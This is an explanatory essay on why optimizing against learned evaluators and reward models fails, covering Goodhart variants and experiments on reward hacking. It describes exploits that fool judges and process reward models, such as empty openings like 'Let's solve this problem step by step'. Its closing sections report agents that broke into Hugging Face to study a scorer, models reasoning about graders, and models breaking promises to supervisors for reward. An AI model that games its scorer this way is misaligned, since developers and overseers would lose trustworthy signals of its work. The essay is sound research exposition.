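The words "on" and "off" are also less precise for plans than for images. Even for small photographs, the number of dimensions depends on the method. Salvatore and colleagues measured about 10 or 20 for a single class, while Melamed and colleagues needed 216 flat directions to capture 95% of the variation across all classes. Text may not lie on a smooth surface at all. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) applied statistical tests to the lists of numbers that language models use to represent tokens. For many tokens, in models including Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, the tests rejected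 the hypothesis that the surrounding points form a manifold.

Whether a plan lies outside the training data also depends on which part of it is measured, because its actions, predicted outcome and real outcome may each be familiar or unfamiliar. In the failing plans on Tian and colleagues' Cube task, for example, the single actions were mostly ordinary, and the problem was their sequence. A measure based on single actions would place these plans inside the data, while one based on whole sequences might place them outside.

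A more practical test for plans is whether more data collected the same way would include similar cases and label them correctly. The oven setting passes, but the additive fails because no baker uses it, and Wall fails because the labels are wrong. Imitation diamonds fail until someone makes one and has it examined.

Developers can't tell from the test whether an unfamiliar plan is bad. Suppose the additive improved the bread, with a true value of −(x − 1)² + y. The planner that used 10 units would have found a recipe worth 10, twice the evaluator's estimate, and the planner restricted to y = 0 would have missed it.

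## What kind of error selection exploits

The evaluator in the bakery had learned nothing about the additive, because no batch contained any. A planner can also exploit something an evaluator has learned correctly. If long answers in the training data are better on average, the evaluator will give long answers high scores, and a planner can raise the score by adding words. How much harm selection does depends on which kind of error produced the extra score.

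### Adversarial examples as features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that many adversarial examples come from patterns that help to classify ordinary images. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so it uses any pattern that predicts the label, even one too faint for people to see. Many researchers once saw adversarial examples as bugs, quirks of a trained network that are unrelated to its task and should disappear as models improve.

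Their definitions assume two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns an input into a number, scaled so that its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if that remains true after an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to every input:

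average of [ minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose f measures a faint texture and averages +0.4 in pictures of cats (y = +1) and −0.4 in pictures of dogs (y = −1), and invisible changes to the pixels can shift it by 1 in either direction. The average of y · f is 0.4 on ordinary pictures and 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 on attacked ones. Using the texture makes a classifier more accurate on ordinary pictures, but under attack the texture points to the wrong animal on average.

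### Learning from wrong labels

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures whose labels looked wrong. They started with an ordinary classifier for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They assigned each class a fixed target, which was another of the ten classes, so all dogs, for example, had the same target. They changed every training picture very slightly until the classifier put it in the target class, then relabeled it as that class. They trained a new classifier from scratch on these pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

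To a person, every picture in this training set looks mislabeled. A classifier that learned from the visible shapes would learn to label dogs, for example, as another class, so it would get almost every test picture wrong. The new classifier got 43.7% right, compared with 10% for guessing. The invisible changes must therefore have contained patterns that also identify the classes in ordinary pictures.

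| How the training pictures were labelled | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, target class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The results for random targets look better but are weaker evidence. A change that pushes a picture towards "cat" may also add a visibly cat-like trace, and a new classifier could learn from that trace. Goh (*Robust Feature Leakage*, 2019) estimated that such traces explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the random version. The fixed rule guards against this because it makes the visible features point consistently to the wrong class, and a faint trace can't outweigh them.

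### Adversarial examples that carry no features

Other adversarial examples seem to be plain bugs. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, designed an attack that pushes one network towards a wrong class while keeping ten other networks on the right one, which removes any pattern the networks share. The attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time but fooled a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, while a standard attack fooled the freshly trained network 52.1% of the time.

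Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with these pictures. The new classifier got 2.5% of ordinary test pictures right, compared with 23.7% for the standard attack at the same settings. It had learned to match the visible shapes to the wrong labels, so the changes contained nothing useful about the classes.

Nakkiran also produced bugs in a task that has no fragile patterns to learn. A network had to distinguish almost black images from almost white ones, with 10% of the training labels wrong. A simple brightness rule still works when every pixel changes by up to 0.9. But a network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on nearly every test image when the pixels changed by 0.01. Stopping training early produced a robust network. Preference data also contain wrong labels, so a reward model that memorizes them might become exploitable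 in the same way.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples are features. They argued that removing bugs won't be enough, because a bug-free model would still use fragile patterns that predict the label. They also noted that Nakkiran's examples didn't transfer to other networks and that a new network trained on them learned nothing, which fits their view that attacks transfer when networks learn the same features.

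Scoring a plan with other, separately trained evaluators can help diagnose a planner's exploits. If they give the plan a low score, the planner's own evaluator probably has an error they don't share, and averaging several evaluators' scores would help. If they all give it a high score, the plan may be good, or they may all rely on the same fragile feature, and averaging won't reveal which.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned how meaningful non-robust features are. They built training sets that contained only robust or only non-robust features, and trained networks on them with four methods. One method used labels, and the others used tasks that don't need them, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. For each method, they divided the accuracy by the accuracy from training on natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios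 was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for learning from labels and contain little other useful information about an image.

The features came from networks trained with labels, which may partly explain why they suited that method best. In any case, a planner can exploit a shortcut as easily as a more meaningful feature. Reward models also learn from labels, so they too can pick up patterns that are useful only for predicting people's choices.

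### Features that overlap inside the network

More recent work looks for the cause in how networks store what they have learned. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, because any one input contains only a few of them. This arrangement is called superposition. Each feature has a direction in the network's internal space, and with more features than dimensions, some directions must overlap. If feature j has strength a_j and a direction v_j of length 1, the network's reading of that feature is

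a_j + sum over the other features i of a_i (v_i · v_j)

Interference is the total that other active features add to a feature's reading because they overlap with it. Suppose 100 other features each overlap with "cat" by 0.05. An ordinary picture contains three of them at full strength, which adds a harmless 0.15 to the reading for "cat". An attacker who activates all 100 at a strength of 0.2 adds 100 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 1, as much as a real cat would.

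Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small networks that had to pass information about many classes through a layer with fewer dimensions. The overlaps predicted the direction of successful attacks with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the overlaps disappeared, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

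The small networks also suggest why attacks transfer. With independent inputs, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations between the inputs forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

The evidence from image classifiers is more mixed. When Stevinson and colleagues compressed ten classes into two dimensions, the overlaps predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89, but with ten dimensions the correlation was 0.16. They claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

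Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, think superposition might be the main cause of adversarial examples. In their small networks, more superposition generally made attacks more effective, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a standard image classifier, they could test only how robustness affects superposition. They measured superposition there indirectly, by how well a second network could reconstruct the classifier's internal activity from a few features at a time.

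Superposition would also explain the relabelling experiment. According to Gorton and Lewis, a tiny change to a picture activates combinations of useful features that interfere with one another, so a new network can still learn from those features. If reward models work the same way, which neither paper tested, an answer could trigger the model's representation of "accurate" without being accurate. A bias toward long answers is a different problem, because the reward model may be measuring length accurately.

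### Length, confidence and agreement

We can extend Ilyas and colleagues' definition to reward models by replacing small changes to pixels with rewrites that leave an answer's quality unchanged. Long answers often contain more information, people who know a subject tend to write about it confidently, and users are often right. Length, confidence and agreement with the user can therefore predict approval in ordinary data, but a language model can increase any of them without improving its answer.

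Length can predict approval well. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained language models with a reward that depended only on length. This reproduced most of the improvement from training on a reward model, though the measure of improvement may itself have favoured long answers. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that reward models tend to prefer answers that state high confidence, regardless of the answers' quality.

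*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing the definition directly. It compared pairs of answers in which one version had more of a single property, such as length, jargon or flattery. Preference models chose that version more than 60% of the time, and their choices conflicted with people's in about 40% of cases. Across the five properties, the average correlation with people's preferences was slightly negative (−0.12), while the average correlation with a strong reward model's preferences was +0.36. The reward model therefore relied on these properties far more than people's judgements justified.

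Sometimes the error is in the approval that the evaluator learns to predict. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings can favour agreeable answers, so even a model that predicted them perfectly would have rewarded some flattery. The added reward probably also weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. OpenAI changed several things at once, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

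### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this happens, which he and David Manheim developed in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). Each corresponds to a different kind of error in an evaluator.

| Kind of failure | Why a high score misleads | Example with answer length | Kind of error |
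|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score is partly true value and partly error | The longest of several drafts has more to tell but is also wordier than usual | Random error |
| Causal | The score goes up with true value in ordinary data, but raising the score doesn't raise true value | The writer adds padding | A non-robust feature |
| Extremal | The score and true value are related differently at extreme scores | Readers prefer 300 words to 100, but not 5,000 to 300 | A rule that holds only within the range of the data |
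| Adversarial | Someone with other aims takes advantage of the measure | A writer paid by the score pads every answer | Any error that this person can find |

The adversarial kind needs a second party with its own aims, but a planner that only maximizes its score can run into the other three.

The same error can be of different kinds depending on how the planner searches. If a planner samples plans at random, a bug in the evaluator behaves like random error, because it favours some plans for no discernible reason. A planner that follows the evaluator's gradient can instead increase that error step by step.

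### The best of 1,000 plans

Random error is the mildest case. Suppose a planner scores 1,000 plans, and each score is the plan's true value V plus an error X. Both follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and they are independent. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is on average 3.24, so the best plan scores about

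3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6

True value and error have equal variance, so on average each contributes half of that score. The chosen plan is therefore worth about 2.3.

The chosen plan is still excellent. A plan worth 2.3 beats about 99% of all plans, and the chosen plan has only about a 0.1% chance of being worse than average. A search with a perfect evaluator would have found a plan worth 3.2. With a million plans, the top score rises to 6.9 and the true value to 3.4, so a longer search finds a better plan but also overestimates its value by more.

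For normal distributions in general, the true share of a high score is

variance of V / (variance of V + variance of X)

If the errors have a standard deviation of 3, a tenth of the score is true value. The best of 1,000 plans then scores 10.2 and has a true value of 1.0, which is still better than a plan picked at random. Independent normal errors therefore can't produce the falling curves that Gao and colleagues measured.

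Smith and Winkler (2006) named this kind of disappointment in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It occurs even when every estimate is unbiased. If three options are all worth 0 and their estimates have independent standard normal errors, the highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so the chosen option is worth, on average, 0.85 less than estimated.

Their remedy is to shrink each estimate towards its prior expected value, and to shrink uncertain estimates more. Suppose plan A scores 4 with an error of standard deviation 1, and plan B scores 5 with an error of standard deviation 3. If true values follow a standard normal distribution, A's corrected estimate is 4 × 1/2 = 2 and B's is 5 × 1/10 = 0.5, so the planner should choose A. This works only if the planner has an accurate measure of each score's uncertainty. If it treats B's error as being as small as A's, it will correct B to 2.5 and choose the wrong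 plan. A wide search may well find plans whose uncertainty the planner underestimates.

### When large errors are not rare enough

When errors are normally distributed, very large ones are so rare that a high score usually also requires a high true value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve as they get larger.

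Suppose true values are still standard normal, but an error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1. One plan in 1,000 is then overrated by more than 10 points, and one in a million by more than 100. Fewer than one plan in 10²² has a true value above 10. A plan that scores 100 therefore almost certainly has a huge error, and its score is almost no guide to its true value. The best-scoring of 1,000 plans is worth about 0.4 on average, compared with 2.3 when errors were normal. The best-scoring of a million is worth only about 0.04, compared with 3.4.

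Kwa and colleagues prove the general result that, as the required score rises, the average true value of the plans that reach it returns to the average of all plans. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. The proof assumes that true value and error are independent, that the error has a sufficiently regular heavy tail, and that the tail of the true value is much thinner. Under these assumptions, the selected plans don't become worse than random ones on average.

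A KL penalty may not prevent this. In the example above, a policy could produce answers overrated by more than 1,000 points one time in 1,000, instead of one time in a billion. Its average score would rise by about 1.5 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.013. Producing answers overrated by more than 100 points one time in 100 would raise the average about as much, but with a KL divergence of 0.08. Rarer, larger errors can therefore raise the score by the same amount with less KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that whenever a policy's reward is heavy-tailed, other policies can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from it. Their theorem doesn't establish that training will find such a policy, and they think other outcomes are more likely under an ordinary KL penalty.

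The opposite result, that the average true value of the selected plans rises without limit as the required score rises, holds if true value has no upper limit and the errors are independent of it and thin out faster than any exponential curve. Without independence, it can fail even if the errors are thin-tailed and average zero at every level of true value. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true values are standard normal, and the evaluator scores every plan perfectly except those worth between −1 and 1, which get a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. A score above 6 is about a million times likelier to come from one of these plans than from a plan worth more than 6, so even a very demanding search will almost always return plans worth no more than 1.

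Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. The rewards were mostly consistent with thin tails, including those for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of 13.35 and gained only about 0.02 reward.

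That search was limited, and Zhang and colleagues' gibberish later outscored good answers on other reward models. But a normal language model would almost never write such gibberish, so it doesn't make the rewards for the model's usual outputs heavy-tailed.

Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell even though rewards seem to have thin tails. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that error and true value are not independent. The answers with the largest errors may have features that people dislike, so selecting for error would also select against quality.

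### From disappointment to failure

Padding shows how error and true value can become linked in this way. Suppose the useful content c of ordinary drafts varies with a standard deviation of 1, and their padding p varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. Readers value the content but dislike the padding, while a reward model has learned only that longer answers tend to be better:

true value = c − 0.5p

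score = c + p

On ordinary drafts, the score correlates with the true value at 0.76, which would look respectable in a test of a reward model. The best-scoring of 1,000 drafts scores about 3.6 and has a true value of about 2.5. It has a little more padding than usual, but most of its score comes from content.

Now suppose reinforcement learning can change how much padding the language model writes. An answer with average content and 10 units of padding scores 10 but is worth −5. Sampling would practically never find it, because its padding is 20 standard deviations above average. The reward model and its correlation with true value on ordinary drafts are the same in both cases, but the search can now add padding without adding content.

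If content is easy to improve early in training, the model may add both content and padding, and its answers will get better. Once further content becomes hard to produce, most of the additional score comes from padding, and true value starts to fall. If readers didn't mind padding, true value would level off instead, unless the padding took up space or effort that content needed.

A feature can also improve answers within the ordinary range but fail outside it. Suppose each 100 words add 1 point of true value up to 300 words, and each further 100 words subtract 1 point. All the answers in the training data have between 50 and 250 words. A reward model that gives 1 point per 100 words is then exactly right about every one of them, and choosing the highest-scoring answer means choosing the best one. But a planner that can write 1,000 words gets a score of 10 for an answer worth −4. This is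 extremal Goodhart, and as with the bakery's additive, more data from the same range wouldn't help.

To predict which of these outcomes will occur, developers need to know which features the planner can change independently of quality, and by how much. They can test this for length or flattery by editing answers, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. They can't test a feature nobody has noticed, and people couldn't see the patterns in Ilyas and colleagues' relabelled pictures.

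## Whether ordinary optimization finds what a deliberate attacker finds

Developers can deliberately attack an evaluator to find unnoticed flaws. The results apply to a planner only if its own search would end at the same flaws. An attack may find exploits that no planner would reach and miss others that a planner would.

### The two objectives

If V(p) is the true value of a plan p and e(p) is the evaluator's error, the two searches are:

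planner: maximize V(p) + e(p)

attacker: maximize e(p)

The planner maximizes the score, which is the true value plus the value function's error, so a point of error helps it as much as a point of true value. The attacker maximizes only the error.

Suppose both search the same plans exhaustively, and the planner ends at p and the attacker at a. No plan scores higher than p, so V(p) + e(p) is at least V(a) + e(a). Rearranging gives

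e(a) − e(p) ≤ V(p) − V(a)

The left-hand side can't be negative, because no plan has a larger error than a. The planner's plan is therefore never worse than the attacker's, and if its error is smaller, its true value is higher by at least the difference between the two errors. If true values differ by at most 2 points across all the plans, the error of the planner's plan is within 2 points of the largest error. If all the plans are equally good, the two searches have the same solutions.

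The narrow attack on a photograph is a case of this kind, because the change is too small to alter the correct label. Zhang and colleagues created another when they scrambled the language model's answers, so that a search could find only gibberish. A planner that can't do its task is in nearly the same position, because the true value of its plans stays near zero whatever it tries, and only the evaluator's errors can raise their score.

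When errors are random and independent, the planner's chosen plan has only part of the error that an attacker would find. In the earlier example of 1,000 plans, where true value and error both follow a standard normal distribution, the attacker picks a plan with an average error of 3.2 and an average true value of 0. The planner picks one with an average of 2.3 for both, which is 71% of the attacker's error. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the planner's plan has 95% of the attacker's error and an average true value of only 1.0.

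To mislead a planner, an attacker has to find plans that the evaluator both overrates by a lot and scores highly. If the evaluator overrates a plan worth −100 by 50 points, the plan still scores −50, and no planner will choose it. The attacker also needs some estimate of true value to measure how much a plan is overrated, whereas the planner needs only the score.

### An attacking policy and an over-trained one

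Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, ran both searches against the same reward models. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger reward model, here with 70 billion parameters, stood in for human judgement. They used it to relabel a preference dataset, then trained two 8-billion-parameter proxies on the result, which differed only in the order in which they saw the data. The attacker targeted the first proxy, R₁, and used the second, R₂, as a rough estimate of true value.

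They then trained a language model by reinforcement learning to attack R₁. Its reward for an answer was

R₁ − λR₂, if R₁ scored the answer above the average ordinary answer to that prompt

R₁ − C, otherwise

The constant C ensured that any answer below the threshold earned less than any answer above it. They set λ at about 10, which makes this attacker much more extreme than one that maximizes the plain gap between R₁ and R₂. Take an answer that scores 2 on R₁ and 1 on R₂, and another that scores 0.1 and −2. A planner that uses R₁ prefers the first. The attacker's reward is −8 for the first and 20.1 for the second, so it favors answers that score very low on R₂ and just above average on R₁.

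For comparison, they trained another copy of the language model on R₁ alone, for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

Bukharin and colleagues counted success in two ways. Under the standard criterion, an attack succeeds if it produces two answers that the target and the gold model rank in opposite orders. Two similar answers can meet this criterion by chance. The strict criterion requires the target to score the answer above the average ordinary answer, while the gold model scores it more than 1.96 standard deviations below the average. If the gold scores are normally distributed, about 2.5% of ordinary answers score that low.

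They also attacked three leading reward models that other developers could download. In that test, people compared 50 pairs of answers for each method without knowing which method had produced each answer.

| Target and criterion | Policy trained to attack | Policy over-trained on the score |
|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter proxy, standard criterion | 100% | 7.6% |
| 8-billion-parameter proxy, strict criterion | 100% | 1.3% |
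| Skywork-Reward-Gemma 27B, human judges | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B, human judges | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4 340B, human judges | 79% | 18% |

The first two rows come from test prompts the attacking policy had not trained on. Most of the over-trained policy's answers were good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. The roughly 20% figures for the downloaded models probably overstate how often it exploited them, because reward models and people also disagree about ordinary pairs of answers. A much cruder method, which swaps words for synonyms, got 13% to 20%.

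The attacking policy found a different flaw in each of the three models. Skywork gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt. Llama-Nemotron did not penalize nonsense in the middle of a long answer, and Nemotron-4 gave unexpectedly high scores to answers without punctuation. The attacks on Skywork worked weakly on the other models, and the two Nemotron models shared no flaws.

These results support the sceptics, who expect a planner to miss most of what an attacker would find, but the short training runs limit the comparison. The policy trained on R₁ did best after 50 steps, so "over-trained" means 150 steps, or 240 with the downloaded models. Gao and colleagues found that true value declines gradually after its peak, so training that stops this soon may have reached only the beginning of the decline. A run of 1,500 steps might have given a very different figure.

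The attacker also had advantages besides aiming at errors. For each test prompt it wrote four answers, and the researchers kept the one on which R₁ and R₂ disagreed most. The large λ mattered even more. On the training prompts, the attack met the strict criterion 93% of the time, compared with 16% for a version that weighted R₁ and R₂ equally and 2.9% for the over-trained policy. Much of the attacker's advantage therefore came from how strongly its objective favored bad answers. A version without the threshold never succeeded, presumably because it produced answers that both proxies scored badly.

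Some evidence suggests that the two searches exploit related errors. When Bukharin and colleagues retrained a reward model on the attacks, ordinary training against it could keep improving answers for two to three times as many steps. If the attacker's exploits were unrelated to those an ordinary optimizer finds, correcting them should have made little difference.

Checking a policy's answers with another AI model may not reveal whether the policy has found an exploit. People judged 83% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron successful, but Llama 405B, a larger model from the family Llama-Nemotron is based on, agreed in only 24% of cases. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that AI judges can be vulnerable to the same attacks as reward models.

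### A model that withstood the attack

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found an evaluator that withstood a deliberate attack but then failed completely under ordinary training.

They studied three process reward models, which score a worked solution step by step instead of scoring only the final answer. Two came from the developer Skywork, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Both estimate the chance that the solution will succeed after each step, and the last estimate is the solution's score. The third, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, estimates whether each step is correct, and the lowest estimate is the solution's score.

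The first test used fixed edits, with no search. Rewording a solution, reordering a step, or making the text longer or shorter changed the average score by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. A good model's score should barely change after such edits but fall sharply after mistakes. When the researchers inserted a false assumption into the reasoning, the Qwen model's score fell by 0.78 on average, but the larger Skywork model's fell by only 0.15. When they changed the numbers in the question but not the solution, the Qwen model's score fell by 0.85 and the Skywork model's by 0.45. On these edits, the Qwen model seemed better at distinguishing mistakes from harmless changes.

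In the second test, a gradient attack, Tiwari and colleagues took eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, and searched for up to 100 extra tokens that would raise the solutions' average score. Tokens are discrete, and a program can't move gradually from one to another, so the attack began with a blend of many tokens at each position and used the model's gradient to adjust the proportions. A growing penalty on mixed positions pushed each blend towards a single token. The researchers then added the same tokens to eight flawed solutions from the 2025 competition.

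| Process reward model | 2024 solutions, before | 2024 solutions, with 100 tokens | 2025 solutions, before | 2025 solutions, with 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.237 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork 7B | 0.287 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.658 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The smaller Skywork model gave wrong solutions nearly the highest possible score when the attack added the right string of tokens to the end, mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". The larger Skywork model's scores changed only slightly. Qwen's model scored the solutions lower with the extra tokens than without them.

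The third test was ordinary reinforcement learning. Tiwari and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on the 2024 problems, using only the process reward model's score as the reward. With the smaller Skywork reward model, the score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while the share of correct answers peaked at 3–4%, or about one of the 30 problems. With Qwen's reward model, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and the share of correct answers fell to zero. The language model had learned to answer every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

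### Why resisting the attack didn't help

The attack on Qwen's model was more restricted than the training because it had to keep the flawed solution and could only add text between the question and the solution. The lowest-scoring step determines the score, so the added text had to make every bad step look correct at once. The language model could write anything, so it avoided bad steps by writing nothing of substance. An attacker with the same freedom would probably have tried a very short answer. The experiment therefore shows that a failed attack doesn't guarantee safety against a planner with more options than the attacker had, but not that optimizers are generally more dangerous than attackers.

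The attack was also weak. Its search ended with a lower score than it started with, and a better method might have raised it.

One can also doubt whether the evaluator made a mistake, since the empty sentence contains no false step. If the Qwen model's task is to find false steps, a score of 1.0 is correct, and the problem is that its developers also wanted a solution. The sentence is then not an adversarial example by the standard the model was trained to predict. An attacker looking for wrong predictions would not count it as a success, but an optimizer will find it because it scores well. Either way, the result is useless to a developer who needs a language model that can solve problems.

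### How much of the gain was style

With the smaller Skywork model, the trained language model kept writing long solutions. Tiwari and colleagues tested whether these scored well for their content or their wording. They had the solutions to the 2025 problems reworded without changing the mathematics, then scored them again.

Training raised the average score of the language model's solutions from 0.246 to 0.641. Rewording the trained model's solutions lowered the average to 0.472, removing 43% of the gain. That part of the gain depended on wording, which is irrelevant to whether a solution is right.

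The other 57% of the gain survived rewording, but it doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning. The share of correct answers on the training problems hardly changed, so much of the surviving gain probably came from content that looks like mathematics but doesn't lead to a correct answer.

The test of fixed edits did not show this. Rewording ordinary solutions lowered the larger Skywork model's score by only 0.02 on average. The two tests used Skywork models of different sizes, which may explain some of the difference. But the results would probably differ even with the same model, because training selects for wording that the evaluator overrates, and ordinary solutions contain little of it.

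The gradient attack used only eight solutions for the search and eight for the test, so its averages are uncertain. The researchers' chart of the successful attack also starts from a score of 0.11, not the 0.237 in their table. More importantly, the language model was too small to solve many AIME problems. As the inequality above implies, when true value can barely change, maximizing the score is almost the same as maximizing the error. A stronger language model could have raised its score by solving more problems, and might have done that first. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens when the model can find good answers.

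### The same sentence in another experiment

A different kind of evaluator failed in almost the same way. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) were training a language model with another language model as the judge. The judge receives the question, a correct reference answer and the response. The reward is 1 if the judge classifies the response as matching the reference and 0 otherwise.

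In one ordinary training run, the language model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. It wrote only openings such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and the judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, kept approving them. These approvals were clearly errors, because the judge was given the correct answer and the responses contained no answer. The doubt about Qwen's process reward model therefore doesn't apply here.

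Zhao and colleagues then used the openings, and replies such as a single colon or a blank space, as deliberate attacks on other judges. On a set of questions from many subjects, the original judge approved the reply "Thought process:" 67% of the time. The rate was 73% for Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, 29% for GPT-4o and 0.5% for Claude 4. A larger judge wasn't necessarily safer. Over ten such replies, the average approval rate was 51% for the Qwen judge with 72 billion parameters and 9% for a version with 7 billion.

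In this case ordinary optimization found the exploit first, and the attackers copied it. The exploit was easy to find because many answers already begin with such openings, and training only had to make the language model stop there.

As a rough example with a KL penalty, suppose the starting model stops after writing only an opening in one of every million answers. With β at 0.05, the penalty for always doing so is about 0.7, which is less than the reward of 1 for a response that the judge always approves. If the starting model's average reward is below 0.3, always stopping after the opening scores higher, even after the penalty.

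Exploits found by deliberate search can carry a far larger KL penalty. The best token sequence Kwa and colleagues found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the starting model. A model that always wrote it would incur a penalty of about 67 points at the same β, for a reward only about 2 points above average. The penalty should steer an optimizer away from such a sequence, but it doesn't apply to an attacker who can type in any text.

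The probability of an exploit under the starting policy may therefore be a better predictor of whether ordinary training will find it than the size of the error. This fits the empty openings, and perhaps also Bukharin and colleagues' result, since a language model rarely omits all punctuation or inserts nonsense into an essay. A low starting probability offers less protection when developers use a weak penalty or train for a very long time.

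### Agents that study the scorer

None of these optimizers needed to know anything about its evaluator. A language model that repeats an empty sentence may have no concept of a judge, because training made the sentence more likely. More capable agents often know that something will score their work, and they can investigate how the scorer works as they would any other part of their surroundings. An agent that then looks for the scorer's errors is carrying out a targeted attack as a step in an ordinary plan to get a high score.

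*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) makes a similar distinction using the four kinds of Goodhart failure. It classifies writing an empty program that happens to pass the tests as extremal Goodhart, and reading the checking program to extract the expected outputs as adversarial Goodhart.

A serious incident in July 2026 seems to have involved this kind of attack. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

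Training on scores may encourage agents to think about the scorer even if nobody intends it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined a part of the training of o3, one of the company's reasoning models, that came before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no tasks of that kind. Reasoning about grading and oversight in general also increased, including in tests of engineering skill. Longer reasoning didn't explain the change, since the increase also appeared in a test where reasoning length stayed about the same.

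A model can think about its scorer without exploiting it. Successful cheating remained very rare in o3's training tasks over the same period, though in many of the alignment tests the rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed about as high as before. The researchers describe thinking about the scorer as harmless in itself but necessary for getting around oversight.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's beliefs about its grader change its behavior. They call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards, so a model that scores well without such beliefs doesn't count.

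A reward-seeking model usually behaves like one that does what its developers want, because the grader normally rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these were reversed. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies couldn't imitate an example.

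Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. With a version of o3 from late in training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. With an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so beliefs about the grader had come to influence the model's behavior more as training went on.

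These models did what they thought the grader wanted, which is different from looking for its mistakes. But a model that acts on its beliefs about the grader can also exploit a mistake it knows about. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, some of these models, versions of o3, searched for or read the grader in up to a third of attempts.

Weaker evidence comes from another family of models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in the scoring 0.6% of the time. R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and *EvalSafetyGap* calls it suggestive.

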